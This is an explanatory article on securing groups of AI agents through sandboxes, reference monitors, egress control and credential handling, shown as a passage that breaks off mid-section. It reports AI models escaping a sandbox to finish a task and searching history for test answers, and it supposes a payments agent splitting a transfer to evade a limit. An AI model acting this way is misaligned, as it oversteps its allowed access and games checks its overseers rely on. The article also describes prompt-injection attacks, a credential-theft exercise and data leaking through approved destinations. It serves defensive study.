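# Secure execution environments for groups of AI agents that handle sensitive data and take consequential actions

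## What must a secure environment for a group of agents protect?

A secure execution environment for AI agents is the system they run in, made up of isolation boundaries, permission checks, communication rules and records. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out through tools. People already give agents access to their email, files and online accounts, and some systems divide a task among several agents. The environment has to limit what the group reads, where the data goes and which actions take effect, even when an agent makes a mistake, follows text that an attacker planted or works against its instructions.

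Many of the main ideas date from the early 1970s, when organisations began to share one computer among people who did not trust each other. They needed a way to run an unknown program next to data they could not risk losing. With agents, the unknown program is a language model, whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading its code.

### How an agent works

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper illustrates the loop with a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, the ordinary program around the model, combines the request with the chat history, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model uses this text to generate a tool call, which is a request to run code, read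 data or use a service. The first call is for the forecast. The runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, and the model generates a call to write the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the number of steps reaches a limit.

The model therefore only produces text, and the runtime turns some of that text into actions, so a check between the two can stop an action before it happens. But the model receives the user's request, the employer's rules and the contents of a web page as one body of text, and nothing in that text enforces the difference between them. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text that an agent reads as data steers it as an instruction would.

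Developers cannot simply remove the weakness, because the ability that causes it also makes agents useful. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool's documentation has to change what an agent does, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. They distinguish a harmful injection from a welcome adjustment by where the new text came from and how much it changes the task, but an agent usually has no reliable record of either.

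Most agents also have memory that outlasts a session. If an attacker's text gets into that memory, it returns each time the agent starts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this danger. Agents also need credentials, which are the keys and passwords they use to access other services. An agent can give away any credential inside its sandbox, the boundary that limits the files, processes, networks and devices a program can reach. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, keeps the user's credentials outside that boundary.

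Two protocols standardise much of the traffic. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium, describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard way for an AI application to use tools and access context. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for independent agents to delegate and manage work, but does not describe what the other agent does inside its own process.

### Three agents at one employer

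Suppose an employer pays moving costs for staff who relocate to another office, and three agents handle the claims. A records agent reads personnel files, a research agent reads the web, and a payments agent can send money. When a manager opens a claim, the records agent looks up the employee's destination and the most the employee may receive. The research agent finds a typical moving price for that city. The payments agent then prepares the payment.

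Each agent's requests to anything outside it go through a supervisor, a separate component that checks them against policy. Depending on the system, this component may be called an orchestrator, a gateway or a proxy.

| Agent | May read | May do | Must never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The personnel file of the employee named in the claim | Send the destination city to the research agent; send the employee number and the ceiling to the payments agent | Change a file, use the web or pass on any other detail |
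| Research | The destination city and public web pages | Return a price and the address of the page that gave it | Read a personnel file or hold a payment credential |
| Payments | The employee number, the ceiling and the price | Prepare one transfer, up to the ceiling, to the account in the payroll register | Pay another account or release a transfer without approval |

The employer also has rules for the group as a whole. Personal details from a file must not leave the company, except the bank details that an approved transfer needs. Payments must go only to payees the employer has authorised and stay within authorised sums. Agents may use text from the web to help set the price, but never to choose the payee or decide to open a claim. These rules need separate attention because the three agents can together break one even if each keeps to its own row of the table.

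### Data and effects

Computer security has long treated the theft of information and the sabotage of a system as separate problems. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder divided violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They noted that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. For agents, protecting data means preventing unauthorised release, while controlling effects includes preventing unauthorised modification and denial of use. An effect is a change that outlasts the agent's own computation or becomes visible outside it, such as a payment, a message or a deletion.

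An environment can solve one of these problems and fail at the other. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and limits the network destinations that the code can contact. An outside party reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network control allowed this because it checked only that the destination was on the approved list, not whose account would receive the files. The documents could therefore leave without the code breaking out of the virtual machine. The opposite failure is also possible in Cowork. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised agent confined to the user's chosen folder could still damage everything in it.

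Protecting data and controlling actions are also separate problems for the relocation claims. Even if the employer blocks every route by which personnel data could leave, the payments agent may still send the right sum to the wrong account. Requiring two managers to approve every transfer makes the money safer, but an agent can still leak a salary in a web search. Some actions raise both problems. A transfer, for example, moves money and also sends the text in its reference field to the recipient's bank.

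The two kinds of failure also differ in the traces they leave. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives data to a program somebody else wrote. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence. If it passes the data to the program's owner, there will generally be no sign of it. The employer would probably hear about a missing relocation payment within days, but might never hear about a copied medical note.

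### Where the harm can come from

Anthropic groups the risks to its own products into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. A shared environment must also guard against a compromised agent within the group and an untrusted operator of the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, lists both as adversaries.

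A user can do serious harm without meaning to. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent harmful instructions, which included sending out login credentials. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards looked for departures from what the user wanted, but these instructions came from the user. Asking people to approve each step is a weak remedy because users of the same agent accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. The manager who opens relocation claims could paste in a stranger's instructions just as easily, and a dishonest manager could write harmful ones deliberately.

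Models can misbehave even without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers expect more capable models to make fewer obvious errors but to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a payments agent with a transfer limit might split one large payment into two smaller ones to complete a claim.

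The research agent is the obvious way in for an outside attacker, since anyone can publish a web page. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that prompt injection succeeds against its Claude Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. Anthropic is reporting on its own model, but even if the figures are accurate, they show the limits of relying on the model's resistance, because an attacker can publish a hundred pages. Attackers can also use conventional attacks against the runtime and the supervisor.

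Once a web page has steered the research agent, that agent becomes a threat to the other two. Dividing the work can help, because an agent that reads the web and returns only a price keeps hostile text away from the agent that handles money. But Anthropic warns that this backfires if the receiving agent trusts the other agent's message more than it would trust the web page. Passing through an internal agent doesn't make the price any more reliable than the page it came from.

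All of these controls run on top of software that the machine's operator controls. Forough and colleagues explain that a cloud provider with control of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read an agent's working text whatever protections the application adds. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas of memory, address this threat, but they don't stop the agent from reading and obeying the poisoned web page.

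It is not always clear in advance which of these causes is present, but some controls work regardless. If a payment credential never enters the research agent's sandbox, no careless user, misbehaving model or attacker can extract it from there. This is the main argument for putting limits in the environment as well as in the model. The exception is the operator, who may control the machine that enforces the limits.

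### The confinement problem

Lampson's confinement problem is the classic statement of the data side of the problem. A customer can already stop a borrowed program from opening files it has no right to open. But the program needs some of the customer's data to do its work, and the customer must prevent it from passing that data to anyone else. Lampson required that any program be unable to leak data once confined, but not that every program still work under confinement.

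Lampson found that a program can leak data in unexpected ways. It can write the data to storage that the program's owner reads later. It can hide data in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services. It can also vary its load on the machine, so that another program can decode the data from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of path, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

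Total isolation, under which a program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program, is sufficient to confine it. Lampson judged this rule quite impractical, and it would leave the payments agent unable to pay anyone. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or also confined.

Because confinement is transitive, if the employer confines the records agent, then the research agent, which receives messages from it, must be trusted or confined too. The research agent cannot be trusted, because it reads pages that strangers write, and it cannot be fully confined, because every page it requests sends something to an outside server. The employer's remaining option is to restrict what the records agent can tell the research agent.

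Under Lampson's principle of masking, which covers this case, the caller rather than the confined program determines what goes into each channel that might carry a secret. The supervisor could take the destination city straight from the claim form, so that the records agent cannot influence the message. Lampson also allowed accepting some leakage and limiting its amount, which takes less work. If the records agent may choose one name from a list of 32 cities, each message carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Twenty such messages could carry 100 bits, enough for a salary and a date of birth, so the supervisor has to limit the number of messages as well as their form. The timing of the messages can carry further information.

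The requirement that a confined program keep nothing between uses is hard to apply to agents, because their developers add memory on purpose. A records agent that remembers yesterday's claim can reveal it while handling today's. Lampson's method also depends on listing and blocking every channel, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

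### The reference monitor

Lampson's solution depends on a trustworthy supervisor. The year before, a panel working for the United States Air Force had set out what would make such a component trustworthy. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders off the machine would not address the panel's main worry, which was a malicious user with legitimate access. An agent poses much the same danger because it has valid permissions that it could misuse.

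The panel's answer, in Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required three things of any mechanism that implements the idea:

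- It must resist tampering, since a program that can alter the check can remove it.
- It must mediate every access. If some software bypasses the check, that software becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson applied these tests to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. If the operating system counted as the monitor during that time, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also warned that when a team of attackers fails to break into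 a system, the owner learns only that this team failed.

Anderson wanted what was later called a small trusted computing base. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Agent systems often have a large one. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the core of an operating system, which should restrict what that user can do. In all four agents they examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who gained control of the text-processing code would therefore be well placed to disable the file access controls.

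Relying on the model itself to enforce the rules creates a deeper problem. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to search for, and they suspect that provable defences built on such a model may be impossible. Anthropic's automatic, model-based check on its coding agent catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, which usefully reduces accidents but still lets about one in six through. For the relocation payments, the supervisor can use a few lines of ordinary code to compare the payee's account number with the payroll register, and the result will be the same however persuasive the web page was.

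Anderson left several matters out of the reference monitor concept, including proof of a user's identity, physical security and the protection of communications. For agents, the more important gap is that a reference monitor checks each access separately. If the records agent is allowed to read a salary and to send messages to the research agent, it can leak the salary by doing one and then the other. Saltzer and Schroeder described control that continues after a program has received information as "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they found few systems that attempted it. Systems usually do this with labels, which record who may read a piece of data and how far its source should be trusted.

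### Least privilege

Even a perfect monitor gives little protection if the list it enforces grants too many privileges. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges necessary for the job. If the records agent can open only one personnel file, a mistake or an attack exposes one employee instead of the whole staff. The principle also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs have any given privilege.

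Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse anything not expressly permitted. If an employer forgets to permit something, a frustrated user will soon complain, but if it forgets to forbid something, the gap may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. They were also wary of systems that store the result of an earlier permission check, because the authority may have changed since. If the manager cancels a claim halfway through, the payments agent's permission to prepare the transfer must end immediately.

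An agent's permissions are hard to set because its job may be defined only by a sentence from its user. The developer of a phone app, by contrast, knows the app's purpose and can settle its permissions before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. But by then the agent has read text from other people, which could influence any attempt to work out the new permissions from the conversation. Clearing the agent's working text first is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

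The employer in the relocation example largely avoids this difficulty because every claim follows the same pattern, so an administrator can write the permissions beforehand. A general-purpose assistant may be given any task, so it needs a trustworthy way to derive the permissions for each one. Christodorescu and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

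## How does a sandbox limit what an agent can reach?

A sandbox can protect its host, the machine it runs on, without information about the agent's task. It restricts the agent to the same files, processes, networks and devices whether a user asks the agent to comment on an issue or summarize it. This limits the damage when somebody sets the agent's permissions badly, though the sandbox can't determine the narrowest permissions for each request.

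The limit has to apply beneath the agent's own software, because agents often write programs and run them. Suppose the research agent in the relocation example writes a script to compare moving prices. A supervisor that inspects tool calls can refuse to run the script, but once the script starts, it can't control any other programs the script launches. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends operating-system limits, which cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

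The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces most of a sandbox's limits. A program can open a file or send data only by making a system call to the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can still call.

### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

The lightest sandboxes run the agent as an ordinary program and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. Linux has several mechanisms for this, and they work best together. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine, which may exclude other users' programs or the network. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can block rarely needed calls that would expose more of the kernel to attack. A seccomp filter cannot read the file name in a request to open a file, but Landlock can control file access by restricting a process to listed folders, with separate permissions for reading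 and writing.

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that, before starting the agent, sets up namespaces and any seccomp filter the developer supplies. Apple's Seatbelt similarly restricts the agent on macOS, using a profile of rules for files, networks and other resources. In each case, any process the agent starts inherits the restrictions.

WebAssembly relies less on the kernel. A compiler translates the program into a portable instruction format, and a runtime executes it inside its own block of memory. The program cannot make system calls, so it can act outside that memory only through functions that the runtime's owner supplies. This works well for a small job such as extracting a price from a web page. It is less useful for a coding agent, because the agent needs command shells, compilers and package managers, and few of these run in WebAssembly without changes.

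A container packages a program with its own files and libraries, then runs it under namespaces, resource limits and usually a seccomp filter. From inside, the container looks like a separate computer, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. A single flaw in that kernel can therefore defeat all these restrictions at once. The flaw may also stay open after it is discovered, because testing and deploying a patch can take days or weeks, as OpenAI noted when it announced a tool to shield unpatched Linux systems.

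### Sandboxes with a kernel of their own

gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a substitute kernel between the agent and the real one. It is an ordinary program that implements much of the Linux system-call interface. When the agent's code asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request and makes only a narrower set of calls to the host. An attacker would usually need to break gVisor first and the host's kernel afterwards.

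A virtual machine isolates an agent further by running a complete guest kernel on simulated hardware. The hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. An agent that takes over the guest kernel must still find a flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device to reach the host. Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, leave out most of those devices so that they start faster and contain less code to attack. Firecracker is one example, and Kata Containers runs each container inside its own small virtual machine. NVIDIA's guidance recommends running agents on a separate kernel, in either a small or a full virtual machine.

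| Mechanism | What the agent still shares with the host | What must not fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | The kernel and the rules | Little delay, but detailed rules to maintain |
| WebAssembly | The process that contains the runtime | The runtime and the functions it supplies | Developers must compile programs for it |
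| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the container's settings | A short start-up and an image to maintain |
| gVisor | A narrow part of the kernel's interface | gVisor and the calls it still makes | Slower system calls; some software won't run |
| Small virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and a few simulated devices | The hypervisor and those devices | Memory for a second kernel; limited device support |
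| Full virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and more simulated devices | The hypervisor and all of those devices | A slower start, more memory and a second operating system to maintain |

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order is not reliable. A full virtual machine is not necessarily safer than a small one, because its extra devices give an attacker more code to target. A WebAssembly program that can call only two harmless functions may be more tightly confined than a program in a container. Configuration also matters. If the employer puts its whole personnel archive inside a virtual machine, the records agent can read more there than it could in a container that holds one file.

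Established isolation mechanisms have a mixed record in practice. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor held up across its products, while software it had built around them failed. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) expresses less confidence in the established mechanisms, because agents have escaped both containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software flaws. Developers still have good reason to prefer a mechanism that attackers have tested for years over a new one, but relying on any single mechanism would be unwise against an agent that can search for flaws itself.

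The security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers to nest several defences in *Sandboxing and AI*, with gVisor inside a managed container cluster and monitoring throughout. Nesting helps most when the layers do not depend on the same component. Two ordinary nested containers share a kernel, so one kernel flaw could compromise both.

### Files, workspaces and computing resources

An agent usually needs some of the host's files. A mount makes a chosen folder on the host appear inside the sandbox, while the rest of the disk stays out of reach. In Claude Cowork, a mount can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The employer could give the records agent a read-only mount containing only the file of the employee named in the claim.

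The no-delete mode suits a folder where an agent adds documents to a user's existing work, because the agent cannot delete files in a mistaken clean-up. An agent with write permission may still overwrite a document with something worse, so the user also needs earlier copies.

Mounts also need careful path checks because a folder can contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to files elsewhere. Anthropic warns that software must follow any such link before deciding whether a path lies inside the permitted folder. Otherwise, a link in a permitted folder can give access to a forbidden file. For business customers, Anthropic lets administrators restrict which folders users may mount.

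Some sandboxes have only a temporary workspace, which the system deletes when the session ends. Deletion removes leftover personal data and any harmful file that an attacker planted for the agent to open in a later session. This brings the sandbox closer to Lampson's rule that a confined program should keep nothing between uses. The agent also loses unfinished work unless the system copies it elsewhere, and that copy needs its own protection. When a workspace has to last longer, NVIDIA recommends managing the sandbox's life cycle so that code, intellectual property and secrets do not build up in it.

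The environment must also limit processor time, memory, disk space and the number of processes. On Linux, containers usually do this through control groups, a kernel feature that measures and caps what a set of processes uses. Without these limits, a research agent stuck in a loop could fill the disk and stop the payments agent from working. Strong isolation does not remove this danger. Abdollahi and colleagues place each agent in a virtual machine with hardware-protected memory, but their guarantees exclude denial of service.

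Fixed resource shares also weaken covert channels that depend on the machine's load, but don't close them, because programs can still compete for other shared hardware. A cap that is too low stops legitimate work, so administrators need some knowledge of the job to set it.

### When a trusted program reads the agent's files

A file written inside a sandbox can cause harm after it leaves, even if the sandbox enforced every rule correctly. Suppose the research agent produces a spreadsheet of moving prices and a manager opens it. The manager's spreadsheet program runs with the manager's permissions, so any active content in the file gets access that the agent never had. It would be safer for the agent to return a plain number and a web address, which the supervisor can check before anyone uses them.

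Coding agents often face this problem because development tools read many settings from the project folder. Some settings define hooks, which are commands that run automatically when a certain event occurs. Others contain commands that start the local servers that provide an agent's tools. NVIDIA points out that these commands often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the settings may therefore be able to choose what a more privileged program does next.

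NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory: restricting network connections, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking all changes to the agent's configuration files, even those inside the workspace. Under the third control, the user can edit a configuration file by hand but cannot approve an edit by the agent, so the user cannot weaken the protection by approving a change in a hurry.

The order in which a program reads files matters too. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports about its coding agent, Claude Code, that involved code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded a project's settings at start-up before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed it to wait for the user's agreement before reading or running project settings.

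These measures do not cover the code that a developer asks an agent to write. If the developer later runs that code outside the sandbox, it has the developer's permissions. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user responsible for inaccurate or manipulated output, but it recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and every process it starts. Developers can then test the code inside the sandbox, though someone still has to review it before it leaves.

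### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it chose a different boundary for each of three products, based on where the code ran and whether a typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

The chat service claude.ai runs generated code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot access the user's computer, and its files last for one session. Anthropic's main concern here is protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. Users do not have to approve commands, but the agent cannot work directly on their local files.

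Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where it can use local files and tools. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic then added a local sandbox, built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%.

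Anthropic interprets the high approval rate as a sign of fatigue, since people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. NVIDIA warns of the same problem. But the rate alone does not show that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Judging how well users reviewed requests would require knowing how many harmful ones they saw and how many of those they refused, and Anthropic does not give either number.

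The 84% figure measures convenience, not safety. Users now see about 16 prompts for every 100 they saw before the change. They may read those 16 more carefully, but the figure doesn't show whether they do or how many attacks were stopped. Both numbers come from the company's own products, whose users are mostly developers, and may not apply to managers who approve relocation payments.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. This can work when an attentive expert oversees one agent, but Anthropic doubts that it will work well for groups of agents. Claude Code's automatic check wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses some overeager actions, so Anthropic does not treat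 it as a replacement for the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox also allows more reading than NVIDIA recommends. NVIDIA advises blocking reads of files outside the workspace. Those files can include stored credentials, and if a sandbox lets an agent read them, only the network restrictions keep them secret.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic does not expect its users to understand a command before they approve it, so the company chose a full virtual machine with a fixed boundary. This guest system has its own kernel, files and processes. Of the files on the user's computer, it can access only the workspace the user selected and a settings folder. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would keep working even if an agent gained full control of the guest. The other four depend on the guest itself.

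### Moving the control loop outside

In the first version of Cowork, the control loop, in which the runtime calls the model and its tools, also ran inside the virtual machine. This helped security because no process outside the machine could make exceptions for the agent. In Claude Code, however, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

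But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the guest. The agent can now respond to the user and help diagnose the problem when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the guest still limits which files and network connections the code can reach.

That judgement is reasonable for the code, but the loop now needs more trust. It handles text that may come from an attacker, and the virtual machine no longer confines it, so a flaw in the loop could expose more of the host than before. Pirch and colleagues found a lack of privilege separation in other agents, which carries a similar risk.

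Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the host. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, much as they do for other installed software. A server on the host can do whatever its own permissions allow, so the virtual machine limits the agent's code but not the tools the agent calls.

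Where an agent's loop runs matters less than what protects it. Red Hat, which is adding sandboxed execution to its own AI platform, studied more than 20 products and found three arrangements. Some put the entire agent in a sandbox. Others run the loop on a managed platform, which sends commands to disposable sandboxes that hold no credentials. The rest isolate only the code the agent generates and leave its main process with full access to credentials and services. Red Hat accepts the third arrangement as a starting point but advises companies to move agents with access to production systems to one of the other two.

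### How OpenShell divides the work

OpenShell, an open-source runtime from NVIDIA, uses separate components to run an agent and to control it. According to Open Source For You, it builds on existing Linux mechanisms such as seccomp, Landlock and namespaces. Its contribution is to combine these mechanisms with a central way to set policy, and it adds no new form of kernel isolation.

An administrator uses the gateway, which creates agents and stores their policies and credentials. For each agent, the gateway launches a supervisor that decides on requests while the agent runs. The compute driver places the agent's sandbox and its supervisor in separate runtimes, such as two containers. It also blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

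Inside the sandbox, a small process called the broker starts the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues describe what happens when the agent tries to use the network:

1. The broker uses seccomp to intercept the agent's request to open a connection.
2. It forwards the request to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor checks the request against the policy and adds a credential if the agent needs one.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the real connection itself and passes data in both directions.

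The broker has no special privileges. If the research agent took control of it, the agent's only permitted network route would still be through the supervisor. The broker also uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can reach. These limits apply to the agent's own process and to any program it writes and runs.

NVIDIA changed this design during 2026. *How OpenShell Works* describes the earlier version, in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described a supervisor that runs completely separately from the sandbox. As a result, an agent that takes over its entire sandbox does not automatically control the component that checks its requests.

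The strength of this separation depends on the runtimes beneath it. If the supervisor and the agent run in two ordinary containers on one machine, they share a kernel, and a kernel flaw could expose both. Separate virtual machines would give stronger protection, with the drawbacks listed in the table. Abdollahi and colleagues go further and run the supervisor in separate hardware-protected memory.

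According to the earlier documentation, administrators can update network policy while the agent runs, but they must recreate the sandbox to change file or process limits. This is inconvenient when an agent turns out to need another folder, but it means nobody can widen the agent's file access halfway through a task in response to a persuasive request.

OpenShell also includes a policy prover that uses formal logic to check a proposed policy against a ceiling set by the organisation. According to NVIDIA, the prover can either show that the permissions stay within the ceiling or identify a specific action that would exceed it. For example, the employer could set a ceiling under which no research agent may read personnel files, then check every new policy against it. The proof covers only the permissions that the prover models, and it cannot show that the ceiling itself is sensible. Biometric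 Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that in a small NVIDIA test, an AI reviewer wrongly approved one proposal among 416 decisions, and OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active.

### What isolation hides from defenders

A sandbox that confines an agent can also hide the agent's activity from security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the processes and files on each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic's business customers found that this software could detect the hypervisor's process on the host, but not the programs running inside Cowork's virtual machine.

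Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not equivalent to live monitoring. Logs may help the employer reconstruct how an agent misused a personnel file, but the agent may have finished by then. An agent in a lighter sandbox such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap is easier to monitor, because its processes still run on the host, where monitoring software can observe them.

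A company could also install monitoring software inside the guest. That would restore a detailed view, but an agent with full control of the guest could disable the software or falsify its reports. A monitor at the boundary is harder to disable and can record file requests and network connections, but it misses much of the computation between them.

In September, NVIDIA (2026) proposed a monitor called Sentry, which runs on a separate processor along the agent's only path to its model. Sentry does not depend on the host's operating system, and NVIDIA claims that it can isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. It is a reference design from a company that sells the hardware, so the claim needs independent testing. Sentry inspects traffic, so it cannot directly observe a script that damages files inside the virtual machine without contacting the model or the network.

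## How can agents use networks and accounts without unlimited access?

A sandbox with no network connection can keep data in, but the research agent needs the web and the payments agent needs to reach a bank. The supervisor can provide some outside access if it controls the sandbox's only route out. Egress control limits which services an agent can contact by restricting the network traffic that may leave an environment. The agent's credentials then determine which accounts it can use at those services and what it can do with them.

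### One request from start to finish

Suppose the payments agent has to prepare a transfer of $2,400 for a relocation claim. A careful supervisor would handle the request in seven steps:

1. The agent asks the supervisor to prepare the transfer. Its request names the claim, the payee and the sum, but contains no password or key for the bank.
2. The supervisor identifies the agent by the connection that the request came through, because an agent could write any name in the request itself.
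3. It checks that the bank is on the list of services this agent may contact.
4. It checks the operation. The agent may prepare a transfer, but may not release one or register a new payee.
5. It checks the accounts. The money must come from the relocation budget, and the payee's account must match the payroll register.
6. It obtains a credential for this operation, attaches it and sends the request to the bank.
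7. It inspects the bank's reply, removes any secrets and passes the rest to the agent.

The supervisor must read the request to check the operation and the accounts. Web traffic is normally encrypted from end to end, so a supervisor that only forwards it can read little more than the destination. To read the rest, the supervisor has to receive and decrypt the agent's traffic, then send it to the bank over a second encrypted connection. This makes the supervisor a more attractive target, since it handles the contents of every request as well as the credentials.

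For the destination check, NVIDIA recommends a short list of approved addresses and separate manual approval for each connection to any other address. A company can also forbid some destinations so that no user can approve them. Even the lookup that turns a website's name into a network address can carry data out, so NVIDIA advises companies to send these lookups only to servers they trust.

Replies from a trustworthy service still need inspection because they can contain text that a stranger wrote. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can examine the results before the model reads them. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do this inspection, although it adds delay and misses some attacks. Checking the logs later is a poor substitute because, if a malicious reply has already led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

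### What an approved destination allows

When an administrator approves a destination, the agent gains every function it can reach there. If the employer approves a file-sharing service so that the research agent can download a price list, the agent may also be able to upload files there, including to a stranger's account.

Anthropic came to see its own approved list this way after the outside report about Claude Cowork. Cowork must contact Anthropic's service to work, so the network control had to allow that destination. But the service also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account if the request carries a key for that account, and the network control did not check the key.

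Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that reads all traffic from the virtual machine to Anthropic's service. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that session. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent with full control of the guest system might be able to disable the proxy. A supervisor outside the guest, as in OpenShell, could make the same check with less risk if all traffic has to pass through it.

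Approving individual operations is safer than approving a whole destination, but it takes more work. Someone has to learn what each service can do, and the service may change. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change how the tool behaves after a customer has approved it. If the supervisor permits only named operations, a new function stays blocked until an administrator allows it.

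Even a permitted search query can contain private text, and the supervisor can't detect whether that text came from a personnel file unless labels stay attached to the data as it moves.

### The February 2026 exercise

In the exercise where an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into entering harmful instructions, the environment didn't stop Claude Code from reading the file that held the colleague's login credentials or from sending its contents to an outside address. The theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, but every run used the same prompt, so that success rate applies only to that prompt.

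Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the theft, and adds that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. Either a file boundary around the credentials or a block on the outgoing request would have prevented it. The file boundary protects the credentials more durably, because the agent cannot leak them even through an approved destination. The network block also protects other data the agent must read for its work.

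The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When staff shared it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack messages. The staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The confused deputy

An agent cannot copy a credential it never receives, so Cowork leaves the user's credentials on the host and gives its virtual machine only a restricted token for each session. Some services accept only permanent keys. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says the only way to keep such a key from the agent is to have a proxy attach it. He also warns that a vault on the agent's own machine does not protect the key.

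But the agent can still misuse a credential it never sees, by sending requests that the supervisor will approve. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original version of this problem, which arose at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write to a system folder, because the compiler kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records.

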